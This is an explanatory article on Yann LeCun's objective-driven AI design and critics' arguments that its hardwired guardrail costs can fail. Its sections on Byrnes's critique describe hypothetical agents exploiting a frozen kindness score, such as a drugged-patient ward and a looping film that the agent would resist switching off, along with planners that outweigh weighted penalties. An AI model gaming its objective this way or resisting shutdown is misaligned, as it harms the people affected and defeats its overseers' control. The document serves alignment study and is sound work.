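# Objective-driven AI with hardwired guardrail costs: the safety proposal and its critics

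## The architecture and the safety claim made for it

Objective-driven AI is a design for AI agents that choose their actions by planning. The agent uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict the outcome of each possible course of action, and takes the one that scores best against an objective. Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed the design in 2022, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He argues that because such an agent only looks for actions that serve its objective, people can make it safe by designing the objective well and building in fixed terms, which he calls guardrails, that penalize harmful plans whatever the task.

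LeCun's design began mainly as an attempt to explain why machines learn so slowly, not as a safety proposal. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper posted on the peer-review site OpenReview, he observed that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while driving systems need huge numbers of labelled examples and trials and are still less reliable than humans. His explanation was that people already have a model of how the world works, so they can foresee a skid without having experienced one.

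### Planning with a world model

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen counter, and a toddler is playing on the floor halfway there. LeCun's robot tries out its actions on a world model before it moves, whereas a robot that learned by trial and error, with a reward for each cup delivered, might collide with the toddler while learning. The world model is a learned component that takes the current state of the room and a possible action and predicts the next state. By feeding each prediction back in with another action, the robot can simulate the whole trip to the kitchen.

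The robot also needs a cost to compare imagined trips. The cost is a number that scores how bad a state is (LeCun also calls it energy). In an invented example, the robot starts four metres from the cup, covers a metre per step and looks four steps ahead. The cost of a state is the distance still to go, in metres, plus 50 if the robot is within arm's reach of a person. Walking straight ahead leaves 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres, which add up to 6, but the second step comes within arm's reach of the toddler and raises the total to 56. Going round the table leaves 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres, a total of 10. The planner, which searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, chooses the detour.

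The robot then takes only the first step of that plan, looks at the room again and makes a new plan. So it doesn't matter that the detour ends a metre short of the cup, and if the toddler crawls away, the next plan can go straight. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun acknowledges that the use of predictive models in control dates to the 1950s. In classical control an engineer typically writes down the equations of motion and the cost, whereas LeCun's agent learns the world model from observation and also learns part of the cost.

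### The modules

The paper divides the agent into six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had sketched the same modules four months earlier, in February.

| Module | What it does | On the cup errand |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Encodes sensor data as a state representation, a list of numbers describing the current state | Registers where the robot, the toddler and the counter are |
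| World model | Predicts later states from a state and an action, and fills in what the sensors miss | Predicts where each step would put the robot |
| Cost | Scores states; combines a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, with a learned part, the trainable critic | Scores the distance to the cup and the closeness to the toddler |
| Actor | Proposes and improves action sequences; contains the planner and a faster reactive policy | Finds the way round the table |
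| Short-term memory | Stores states together with their costs | Keeps a record of the trip |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes the cup, for now, the thing to reach |

LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning one can compute how a small change in its input would change its output. A planner can then trace a high cost back through the world model to the actions that caused it, and adjust them to lower the cost. This method fails where the cost jumps abruptly, and the planner then has to search among discrete options.

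For the world model's state representation, LeCun proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which encodes the present and the future as lists of numbers and learns to predict the second list from the first. He does not want the model to predict future video frames, because nobody can predict every leaf or every ripple in a carpet. Training pushes the encoders to keep as much information as they can while dropping whatever is too hard to predict.

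This matters for safety because the cost module receives only the encoder's representation of the room. A guardrail about toddlers can work only if that representation retains information about them. LeCun suggests adding outputs to the model during training and teaching them to predict chosen variables, which pushes the representation to retain those variables. He proposes this to make representations useful for a class of tasks and does not discuss guardrails there, but the method would seem to apply to them too.

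### The planning loop

LeCun describes one full cycle of planning in seven steps, which run as follows.

1. The perception module encodes the sensor input x as a state s[0], and the cost module scores that state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another, by the rule s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: F(x) = Σ C(s[t]), summed from t = 1 to T.
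5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, and repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has settled on one.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors, and the cycle begins again.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

The notation F(x) leaves out the actions, although the total depends on them as well as on x, and they are the only thing the planner can vary.

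Any safety the design offers comes from steps 4 and 5, where a harmful plan gets a high total and the robot rejects it for a plan with a lower total before moving. This works only if the world model predicts the harm, the cost function penalizes it, and the search finds an alternative with a lower total. If the robot misjudges where the toddler will be, the total comes out low and the robot carries out the harmful plan.

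Real rooms are unpredictable, so the world model must return several possible futures for one action. LeCun handles this with latent variables, extra inputs that stand for whatever the agent cannot know, such as which way the toddler will crawl. With k possible values at each step, there are k^t trajectories after t steps. Even two values per step give 1,024 futures after ten steps, so the planner has to sample or prune. It must also decide how to combine the futures it does examine. The paper suggests minimising the average cost, or a mix of the average and the variance, and the later slides add planning for the worst case. The choice matters for a guardrail because, under a plain average, a collision in one future out of a thousand adds only a thousandth of its cost to the total.

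For longer tasks, LeCun arranges the scheme in levels. An upper level predicts further ahead in less detail ("reach the kitchen, take the cup, come back"), and each state it predicts becomes a goal for the level below, down to individual motor commands. LeCun leaves open how the agent would learn to break a task into such subgoals, and he calls the configurator, which is supposed to do this, the most mysterious part of the proposal.

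### What goes into the cost

The cost of a state is the sum of the two parts in the table:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC the trainable critic. Each is itself a weighted sum of smaller terms:

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s), summed over i = 1 to k

TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s), summed over j = 1 to l

Each ICᵢ is a basic drive that the designers build in. For a robot, LeCun lists the equivalents of pain, hunger and instinctive fear, which measure things like excessive force on the body, dangerous heat or chemicals, and a low battery. He also lists social drives, such as seeking human company and finding human pain unpleasant. Other drives help the agent learn, such as curiosity, or a reward for standing up that gets a legged robot to walk. The TCⱼ terms estimate intrinsic cost beyond the planner's horizon and can also represent subgoals. The agent learns them from its stored record of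 states and costs.

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift in a bad direction. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, however, so that the agent can concentrate on different things at different times. In the 2022 design, each drive is therefore fixed, but its share of the total cost can change.

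He favours steering an agent through a cost for a practical reason. Engineers could program each behaviour directly, but programmed behaviour breaks when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective is free to find another way. If somebody moves the sofa, a robot with a fixed route to the kitchen gets stuck, while one with a cost walks round it. The same freedom lets the planner find bad routes that its designers never considered, and the guardrail terms have to cover those as well.

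### Acting without planning

Planning is slow because the world model has to run many times for each decision, and the agent can plan only one task at a time because LeCun gives it a single world model. He therefore adds a faster way of acting, which he calls Mode-1, and calls planning Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between a fast "System 1" and a deliberate "System 2". In Mode-1, a reactive policy, which is a learned shortcut from state to action, produces the next move in a single pass, a[0] = A(s[0]). To train the policy, the agent plans in Mode-2 and adjusts the policy until its output is close to the planned actions. Several such policies can run at the same time.

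Mode-1 leaves a bigger gap in the safety claim than LeCun's talks suggest. In this mode the agent chooses its action with a learned policy, without using the world model or the cost. The cost module only scores the robot's current state and stores the result. A robot that has fetched a thousand cups may well walk to the kitchen on a policy that imitates careful plans, without any guardrail checking its next step. The policy will probably work in rooms that resemble the ones the robot planned in, but it might fail if, for example, a toddler is in an unusual spot. The paper also allows a safer arrangement, in which the policy only suggests a starting sequence of actions and the planner then improves it, but this gives up much of the speed that makes Mode-1 attractive.

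### From drives to guardrails

The proposal included built-in prohibitions from the beginning. In Meta AI's February 2022 sketch, the intrinsic cost covers damage to the agent and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". The June paper also mentions guardrails in one passage, where LeCun warns that letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He does not spell out what those terms would be, as the online essay *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* pointed out. The essay also said that an agent that plans explicitly, with a model that only predicts, should be easier to inspect than one whose reasons are spread through a single network, provided people can interpret the numbers in the state representation.

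The following summer, in the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023), *Objective-Driven AI*, split the objective into two parts. The task objective measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. The guardrail objective, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", applies to every predicted state along the way. For the cup robot, only the final distance counts as task cost, but touching the toddler anywhere along the route counts against the plan. This version leaves out hunger and curiosity, and guardrails, previously mentioned only in a subordinate clause, are now one of the objective's two parts.

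The wording of the claim also got stronger. The MIT talk closed with the statement that guardrail objectives can make such systems safe. Eight months later, at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said in *Objective-Driven AI* that they make systems "safe by construction", and listed among his requirements that systems be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". No change in the diagrams justified the stronger wording. Both sets of slides also propose solving the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) through trial and error and testing in sandboxed systems. On a generous reading, this reliance on testing is compatible with the safety claim, because the architecture guarantees that the agent consults its guardrails when it plans, and testing has to establish whether they are the right ones. That guarantee is much weaker than what most people would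 understand by "safe by construction".

LeCun has kept to the stronger version since. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a conference session, reports that he compared the task to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation. In 2025 he replied to Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow Turing laureate who had argued that AI needs something like maternal instincts. Crest Africa quotes him proposing to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". In the mathematics of optimisation, "subject to" introduces a condition that a solution must meet, whereas the 2022 formulas add the safety terms to the other terms in a weighted sum. LeCun uses both descriptions and does not seem to distinguish between them.

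### The contrast with language models

LeCun most often contrasts his proposed architecture with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers make these models behave well through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The good behaviour is stored as a tendency in the model's parameters. When a new question arrives, the model continues the text, and the basic procedure does not score the finished answer against a rule before releasing it. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that the systems he wants are safe by design, whereas language models get their safety from fine-tuning.

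LeCun backs this up with a calculation. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1 percent, that is about 37 percent for 100 tokens and under 1 percent for 500. He concludes that such models are doomed without a major redesign. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that a model never recovers from one, and neither assumption holds well. Models often notice and correct a mistake a few lines later, and they now handle far longer outputs than the formula would predict at any plausible e.

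The contrast about safety holds up better because it does not depend on the calculation. The MIT slides describe the alternative for a chatbot. The system first plans its answer as a list of numbers, which it adjusts until a task cost and several guardrail costs (LeCun names factuality, toxicity and style) are low. A language model then turns the planned answer into words. LeCun writes that this removes the need for fine-tuning with human feedback, and that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". For the same reason, he claims the system would be immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training.

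However, the guarantee covers only the numbers the agent plans, not the words the user reads, which a conventional language model writes. Engineers can write a formula for distance to a toddler but not for toxicity, so a toxicity guardrail would have to be a trained network, frozen after training. The design still differs in kind from a conventional language model, because the agent computes a safety score for every answer it plans. Language models have moved some way towards this since 2024. Many now reason at length before they answer, sometimes about whether to answer at all, but they learn this reasoning in training and do not search for an answer that minimizes a fixed cost.

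### What exists today

When LeCun spoke at Harvard, the main world-model work he presented was V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns from video by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a clip. The results he showed were for recognising actions and images. His group was still trying out hierarchical planning on toy problems, and he listed planning with inaccurate world models and learning the cost modules among the open problems.

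In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2. Its researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes actions into account. That version controls a robot arm by the loop described above. Given a picture of the desired result, it samples possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and picks the movements whose predicted representation is closest to that of the picture. The arm makes the first movement, and the system plans again. Arms controlled this way picked up and placed objects in laboratories that did not appear in the training data, which is decent evidence that planning in a learned representation space works for short manipulation tasks.

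LeCun left Meta late in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised a seed round of $1.03 billion in March 2026. The name comes from his time at Meta, where, according to Language Log, he preferred "advanced machine intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence itself quite specialised. The investment is a large bet on world models but provides little evidence about guardrails. V-JEPA 2 minimises only a task cost, the distance to the goal picture, and its successors plan for robots in much the same way. No published system of this family appears to contain a guardrail module, so nobody has yet measured how well one works inside the architecture LeCun proposes.

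## The hardwired intrinsic cost and the comparison with innate drives

LeCun's 2022 paper describes the intrinsic cost in about a page, which is the best guide to what he would build into an agent. He wants the agent to have pain, hunger, fear and curiosity, and to feel good when it sees joy in people nearby, when someone praises it and when its actions visibly change the world. It should feel bad near a fire or while holding a dangerous tool. He expects such agents to have the equivalent of emotions. The intrinsic cost would produce pain and pleasure, and the trainable critic, which anticipates future cost, would produce fear and elation.

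LeCun gives only one sentence to the collapse that immutability is meant to prevent, but we can reconstruct the reasoning. Suppose learning could change the cost formula as well as the robot's behaviour. If colliding with a toddler costs 50, learning could remove that cost either by making the robot walk round the toddler or by changing the formula so that collisions cost nothing. Changing the formula is much easier. An agent that could do this would tend towards a cost of zero in every situation, and would then have no reason to prefer one plan to another. A fixed formula prevents this. It also gives the critic a stable target, since the critic learns by predicting the intrinsic cost.

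However, a fixed formula preserves its designers' mistakes. LeCun's ban on outside changes, read literally, would stop even the designers from correcting the formula once the robot was in use. They would have to get it right beforehand, which is harder for some drives than for others.

### Drives with and without a gauge

LeCun lists the drives together, but engineers would have to build them in very different ways.

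| Drive | What could measure it | How a designer could check the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | A battery gauge | Compare it with a voltmeter |
| Pain | Force and temperature sensors | Apply a known load |
| Curiosity | The world model's own prediction error | Compare the prediction with what happened next |
| Human company | A learned detector of people | Count the people in the room |
| Empathy | A learned estimate of joy or pain from faces, voices and behaviour | Ask the people, and decide whether to believe them |

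A programmer can give a robot an equivalent of hunger in a line or two of code, for example a cost that rises once the battery falls below 20 percent. To plan with this cost, the robot has to predict its charge at the end of a trip, which is fairly easy, and it can soon check the prediction against the battery gauge. LeCun suggests giving the agent a separate model of itself because its own body is more predictable than the rest of the world.

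No instrument measures joy directly, so designers would have to train a network to recognise it and then freeze the network, as they would for toxicity in a chatbot. "Hardwired" would then mean only that a learned component had stopped learning. Like other learned components, the network might go wrong in situations unlike its training data, and because it is frozen, the robot could not learn from the mistake.

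### Submission, empathy and maternal instincts

In 2025 LeCun put two of the hardest drives to measure at the top of his list, prompted by a talk Hinton gave at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that August. Hinton expects AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. He argued that people could not keep such machines subservient forever. In remarks carried by ABC17 News, he said the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He therefore wants researchers to build something like a maternal instinct into AI, though he said it was not clear to him how to do this technically.

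LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI. Crest Africa quotes him naming "submission to humans" and "empathy" as guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* (2025) adds that he wanted many simple rules beneath them, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared these to the instincts that evolution hardwired into animals. He noted that parental instincts also lead people to look after helpless or cute animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

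Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun's reply suggests. Hinton had said that subservience would fail, and LeCun's first guardrail is submission. A mother responds to her toddler's needs but doesn't take the toddler's orders, and she will take scissors away even if the child objects. If a diabetic man told his household robot to bring him a whole cake, submission would favour bringing it and empathy would favour refusing, so the robot's behaviour would depend on how heavily the designers had weighted each term.

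LeCun and Hinton also differ on what would keep the instinct in place. LeCun makes the drive immutable, so the agent's wishes about it should not matter. Hinton expects the agent to protect the drive by choice, because most caring AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct". Hinton's approach would help only if the instinct were right to begin with, since an agent would presumably protect a faulty one just as firmly.

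The rule about swinging arms is close to something engineers can already write. The cost could rise with the arm's speed whenever a person is within reach. This needs a learned detector of people, but anyone can check the result by measuring the distance. Submission is much harder to score because it depends on what a person asked for, whether the person understood the request, and whether the robot did it. The state representation would have to contain all of this before a cost could use it.

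### A score for kindness

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, tried to turn LeCun's sentences about empathy into something an engineer could build. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he presents the result as a guess at what LeCun had in mind and invites LeCun to correct it.

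A robot moves about at random, recording video and sound. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with people, are people nearby feeling joy, is it in human company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? A weighted average, with pain counted negatively, gives each frame a single score. Engineers train a network to predict this score for new frames, then freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost alongside the terms for pain and curiosity. Byrnes calls this network the Prosociality Score Model.

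Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips, so delirious that they thank it repeatedly. He scores the scene ten out of ten for interaction, joy, company and praise, and zero for pain. If each question counts equally and pain is subtracted, the total is 40. A pleasant family dinner might get 7 for interaction, 6 for joy, 9 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, a total of 23.

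Byrnes offers this ward as one of a practically endless supply of odd cases in which the score doesn't match the designers' wishes, not as a prediction of what a robot would build. One commenter pointed out that some moral theories might approve of the ward, since its inmates feel pleasure and want to stay. Byrnes replied that people who hold those theories should not expect to get what they want either, because the agent would probably settle on something stranger that nobody had thought of.

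The ward's high score could come from the questions or from the network. If the raters would have given the scene full marks, the problem is the questions, and better ones would help. One commenter proposed training the network to predict how people today would judge an outcome if they knew all about it and nobody had manipulated them. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's wording is easy to improve, but thought no existing proposal gives strong reason to trust the resulting agent. Even with ideal questions, the network has to extrapolate to situations unlike any that people have rated.

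### The planner as adversary

Engineers usually test a classifier on examples drawn at random from the same source as its training data, so rare mistakes have little effect on the result. A planner instead picks whatever scores best, and a situation can score well because it is good or because the network overestimates its value.

Suppose the frozen network judges 999 situations in 1,000 correctly and wrongly gives the other one the top score. That would be a good test result, but the risk grows with the number of plans the robot compares. With 10 plans, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one leads to an overrated situation. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99 percent. Since the overrated plan has the top score, the robot will usually choose it. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real ones aren't, but the general pattern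 holds without that assumption. The more plans the robot searches, the more likely it is that the winning plan won because of an error, so a better planner makes the same classifier less safe.

In Byrnes's illustration, the agent enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger the prosociality score, and it starts to make its own. While adjusting the settings, it finds that certain textures raise the score far higher than any real person could, and it plays the film on a loop. This is harmless until somebody wants to switch the film off, which the agent would have a reason to resist.

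LeCun's preferred method of planning, tracing a cost back to the actions that caused it, worsens the problem. Researchers who attack image classifiers use a similar calculation to find how each pixel affects the output, then alter the pixels until the network misclassifies the image. The planner has less freedom than these attackers because it controls its actions and not individual pixels, so it will be unable to exploit some of the network's errors. Byrnes adds that the learned critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost, faces a similar problem.

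An obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for leaving familiar situations. Byrnes sees some promise in the idea but thinks simple versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn and invent. The penalty also works against LeCun's curiosity drive, which is supposed to send the agent into situations its model predicts badly, where the score is likely to be least reliable.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent need not fool the classifier if it can control the classifier's input. He compared this to a leader who forbids reports of atrocities in his presence so that he never feels guilty. LeCun's empathy term responds to people nearby, so a robot that finds a crying toddler unpleasant could either comfort the child or go into the next room and shut the door. A good world model would still represent the crying behind the door, but that would help only if the drive counted people the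 robot cannot see, and LeCun doesn't say that it should.

### A frozen cost and a changing representation

A commenter in the same thread raised a difficulty specific to LeCun's architecture. Byrnes had described a network that scores video frames, but the commenter objected that the intrinsic cost receives the state representation instead, as it must to score imagined futures.

Byrnes conceded that this might make misjudgements of unfamiliar scenes less frequent, but he thought it would make the labelling harder. Although people can rate a video, they cannot easily rate a list of numbers that also reflects how the agent is thinking about the scene. He suggested that if someone is physically comfortable but psychologically distressed, the right label might depend on which of the two the agent is attending to.

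He then asked how the intrinsic cost can stay fixed while the representation it takes as input keeps changing. LeCun's agent keeps learning about the world while it acts. Suppose the encoder describes a scene with two numbers, the first for how distressed people are and the second for how loud the room is, and the frozen cost is ten times the first number. An injured man lying quietly on the floor has 0.9 for distress and 0.1 for loudness, so the cost is 9. Suppose further training then swaps the two numbers. LeCun's training criteria don't prevent this, because they require only that the representation as a whole be informative and predictable. The cost formula is unchanged, but the scene with the injured man now has a cost of 1, and a scene with a vacuum cleaner and a loudness of 0.9 has a cost of 9. Real changes would be more gradual and harder to notice.

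LeCun writes that the gradient of the cost, which indicates what changes would lower it, can flow back through the perception module for learning as well as for planning. Training the encoder with that gradient would make this problem worse, because the encoder could lower the cost by learning to represent injured people as comfortable. The cost formula would still be immutable, but the collapse that immutability is meant to prevent would happen in the perception module.

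Roman Leventov, an alignment writer who commented on the post, replied that immutability is a matter of degree, because a frozen module still learns very slowly as engineers replace it between versions. He said they could slow down the world model in the same way, so that the critic, the tools for interpreting the agent and people's understanding of it could keep up. He suggested that the higher levels of the world model should perhaps not change much over any five-year period. He also recalled an idea, which he could not find in the paper, of training separate networks to translate the agent's states into human-readable text.

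Slowing or freezing the encoder would work, and engineers already do it for other reasons. Meta's researchers froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder before training the version that controls a robot arm. But LeCun wants an agent that learns new concepts by watching the world, and an agent with a frozen encoder can only recombine the concepts it already has. The other option is to retrain the cost whenever the encoder changes, but people would then have to check the new kindness score each time.

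In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov (2023) also proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much of each plan's appeal comes from social drives and how much from practical ones, like saving power. Practical drives should dominate when a robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife, while the happiness of the people around it should dominate when it plans a whole day. If a plan departs from the usual pattern, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level. Leventov admits that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with it could also tamper with the intrinsic cost. Byrnes replied that he could not even vaguely picture what code would correspond to the proposal.

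The controller might catch a robot that neglects people to save its battery, but it wouldn't catch the heroin ward, whose appeal comes almost entirely from the social drives. Any monitor that measures kindness by the frozen score repeats that score's errors.

### The amygdala and the hypothalamus

LeCun supports the split between fixed and learned costs by comparing it to the brain, in a passage he labels speculative. He likens the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions, and the trainable critic to part of the prefrontal cortex.

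The amygdala is an odd comparison for an intrinsic cost that must never learn. When a rat hears a tone before each electric shock, it soon freezes at the tone alone, and much of that learning takes place in the amygdala. This makes the amygdala more like LeCun's critic. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* series instead places the innate drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and counts the amygdala, like the cortex, among the parts that learn. The hypothalamus is a better match for the intrinsic cost because it monitors things like body temperature and hormones that signal hunger. LeCun could accept this correction without changing his architecture.

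Placing the drives in fixed circuits makes human sympathy harder to explain. A person can feel sorry for a friend after reading a text message, without seeing a face or hearing a cry. The knowledge that the friend is sad is stored in the cortex, in a pattern that depends on what that person has learned, so no fixed circuit could have it built in. Evolution has somehow connected fixed drives to learned representations that keep changing, and LeCun's intrinsic cost would have to make the same connection. Byrnes guesses that the brain's counterpart of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, certainly not millions, but nobody knows what those lines are. A commenter suggested that they could be extracted indirectly, since GPT-4 had picked up some moral reasoning from human text. Byrnes replied that he knew of no method for deriving a plausible version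 of the drives from text or film of people.

Animals' fixed drives can also misfire in circumstances that evolution never prepared them for. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call an object like the rod a supernormal stimulus, and the agent's textured film would be another. Leventov gives human examples, including social media, pornography and cults, which exploit drives that evolved before any of them existed. He thinks that individuals can't easily defend themselves and that societies have to deal with the problem through governance and incentives, and that the same is probably true for AI.

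Contraception is a slightly different case, because people use it knowingly. The sexual drive works as it always has, but couples can satisfy it without having the children that caused it to spread. Nothing has gone wrong for the couple, but it would be a clear failure for a designer who had installed the drive to produce children, even though nothing had malfunctioned and nobody had altered the drive. The comparison is a little unfair to engineers, who can test a drive against new inventions before relying on it, whereas natural selection has had only a few generations to respond to modern contraception.

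Addiction is a somewhat more encouraging example. Most people who have heard of heroin don't seek it out, even though it would satisfy their innate drives intensely. Byrnes gives himself as an example and says his avoidance doesn't require a special drive against heroin. This is probably partly because the brain learns its expectations from experience, so someone who has never taken the drug feels no craving for it and judges the idea by their existing goals. LeCun's planner has less of this protection, because its world model predicts a future state and the intrinsic cost scores that state directly, before the agent has experienced anything like it. If the model can predict the heroin ward well enough to represent the smiling patients, the ward gets its favorable score during planning.

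### What human kindness proves

The most natural defence of LeCun's proposal is that people have innate drives and are often kind. Byrnes makes this argument himself and thinks it shows that a brain-like AI with kind motives is probably possible in principle. But the argument is weak evidence about any particular design, because people's kindness comes from innate drives and upbringing together. Growing up in a human body, among people, at human speed may be part of what makes people kind, and engineers could hardly reproduce that for an AI.

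Kind treatment doesn't seem to be enough without the right drives. Byrnes points to sociopaths, who feel hunger, pain and curiosity like anyone else but may respond to kindness only while it benefits them. He argues that an agent with only those three drives would have reasons to seek power but no reason of its own to care about people. Adding social drives would give it conflicting motives, as people have, and people regularly put their own interests first. The spillover from parental instinct that LeCun illustrates with cute animals can also be unreliable, since many people who would care for an orphaned lamb also eat lamb. People are also roughly equal in power, and their kindness has developed among others who can resist them. When asked what would happen if humans became vastly more intelligent, Byrnes said he was not sure.

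Byrnes concludes that researchers should work out the intrinsic cost before the rest of the architecture. Otherwise they might discover, and perhaps publish, how to build capable, self-interested agents before anyone knows how to build kind ones. LeCun's field has worked in the opposite order: world models already guide robot arms, but no one has published an empathy term. In December 2025 Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions (a reward is a cost with the sign reversed), and in July 2026 he published notes on aligning AI using human-like social drives.

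## Guardrails as weighted penalties

LeCun's 2022 proposal combines the guardrails and the task in one weighted sum, so a violation raises the total by a limited amount that depends on the guardrail's weight. A plan that violates a guardrail can still score better overall if it lowers the rest of the sum by more than that amount, even when the guardrail measures harm perfectly.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel. Plan A takes the long aisle, has a task cost of 10 and violates no guardrail. Plan B squeezes past a worker into a short aisle. It has a task cost of 2 but violates, once, a guardrail against coming within arm's reach of people. If the weight on that guardrail is w, plan B costs 2 + w, and the planner chooses it whenever w is below 8. If the designer sets w at 20, plan B costs 22, and the guardrail holds for this delivery by a wide margin.

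Suppose the robot now plans a shift of 50 parcels. It has to squeeze past the worker only once, because it can then stay in the short aisle. The total cost over the shift is 500 for the long aisle and 100 for the short one, so a single violation lowers the cost by 400, and a weight of 20 is far too small to prevent it.

| Job | Long aisle, no violation | Short aisle, w = 5 | Short aisle, w = 20 | Short aisle, w = 500 |
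|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel | 10 | 7 | 22 | 502 |
| Shift of 50 parcels | 500 | 105 | 120 | 600 |

The 2022 formula makes long plans especially prone to this, because it adds up the cost over every predicted step. Suppose the household robot is again four metres from the cup, with a penalty of 50 for a step within arm's reach of the toddler, who is sitting in the only doorway. Each step spent waiting adds 4, the distance still to go. Walking past adds 6 for the distance and 50 for the penalty. A robot that plans four steps ahead waits, because 16 is less than 56. A robot that plans 15 steps ahead walks past, because waiting would now total 60. Engineers would normally consider a longer horizon an improvement, but here it leads the robot to violate the guardrail.

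LeCun's later slides avoid this problem by scoring the task only at the end of the plan. The task cost of waiting is then 4 however far ahead the robot looks, and no violation can reduce the task cost by more than the starting distance. But that distance can be large. LeCun illustrates planning in levels with a trip from his office in New York to Paris, where the upper-level cost is the distance to Paris. That is about 5,800 in kilometres, so a guardrail penalty of 50 would prevent very little along the way.

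*SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), a set of slides for a seminar at New York University, describes DINO-WM, a planner LeCun developed with colleagues. Like V-JEPA 2, it minimizes a distance in the representation space. A designer adding a guardrail to it would have to set the penalty in units that come out of training, not in kilometres, and a new encoder could change those units.

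Other drives can also outweigh the penalty for a violation. LeCun's 2022 paper treats pleasure as low or even negative cost, so if each person praising the robot were worth −10, an audience of six would outweigh one step too close to the toddler. Uncertainty also lowers the average penalty. If the warehouse robot predicts a 25 percent chance that plan B will bring it within the worker's reach, the average penalty at w = 20 is 5, and plan B has the lower total cost, 7 against 10. A planner that minimizes average cost would accept any risk up to 40 percent for that one parcel.

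Weighted penalties are reasonable for some rules. People expect an ambulance driver to break the speed limit for a patient with a heart attack, and most would want a robot to scratch the floor if that was the quickest way to put out a kitchen fire. But one of LeCun's examples of a guardrail is a rule against running people over, and hardly anyone would want a robot to weigh that rule against delivering parcels.

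### How large a weight is enough

Optimisation theory gives a precise account of when a penalty does the same job as a rule. Write the rule as a constraint:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

Here x is a plan, f is its task cost, and g is positive when the plan breaks the rule. The penalized version of the problem is:

minimise f(x) + w · max(0, g(x))

The penalty is zero for a plan that complies and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. Willard Zangwill published an early version of the exact-penalty result in 1967. Under this result, there is a finite threshold w* such that, for every weight above w*, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the problem with a strict rule. So a designer doesn't need an infinite weight to get the effect of a strict rule. The standard version assumes that f and g are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips in which a search could get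 stuck) and that at least one plan satisfies the rule with some margin.

Suppose a robot must pass at least one metre from a person, and each metre closer saves c in task cost. If x is the distance in metres and w is the penalty weight, the total cost for x below 1 is c·x + w·(1 − x). This total is lowest at one metre if w is greater than c, and at zero, where the robot touches the person, if w is smaller than c. The threshold c is the rate at which the task cost falls as the required distance is reduced, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier and economists call a shadow price. It depends on the task, and might be 3 for a leisurely errand and 300 for an urgent one.

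When the planner chooses from a finite list of plans, the result holds without assuming convexity. The threshold is the largest saving per unit of violation that any forbidden plan achieves over the best permitted one. It is 8 for the single parcel and 400 for the shift. This version fits LeCun's design better, because learned world models are far from convex and a forbidden plan may be very different from the best permitted one.

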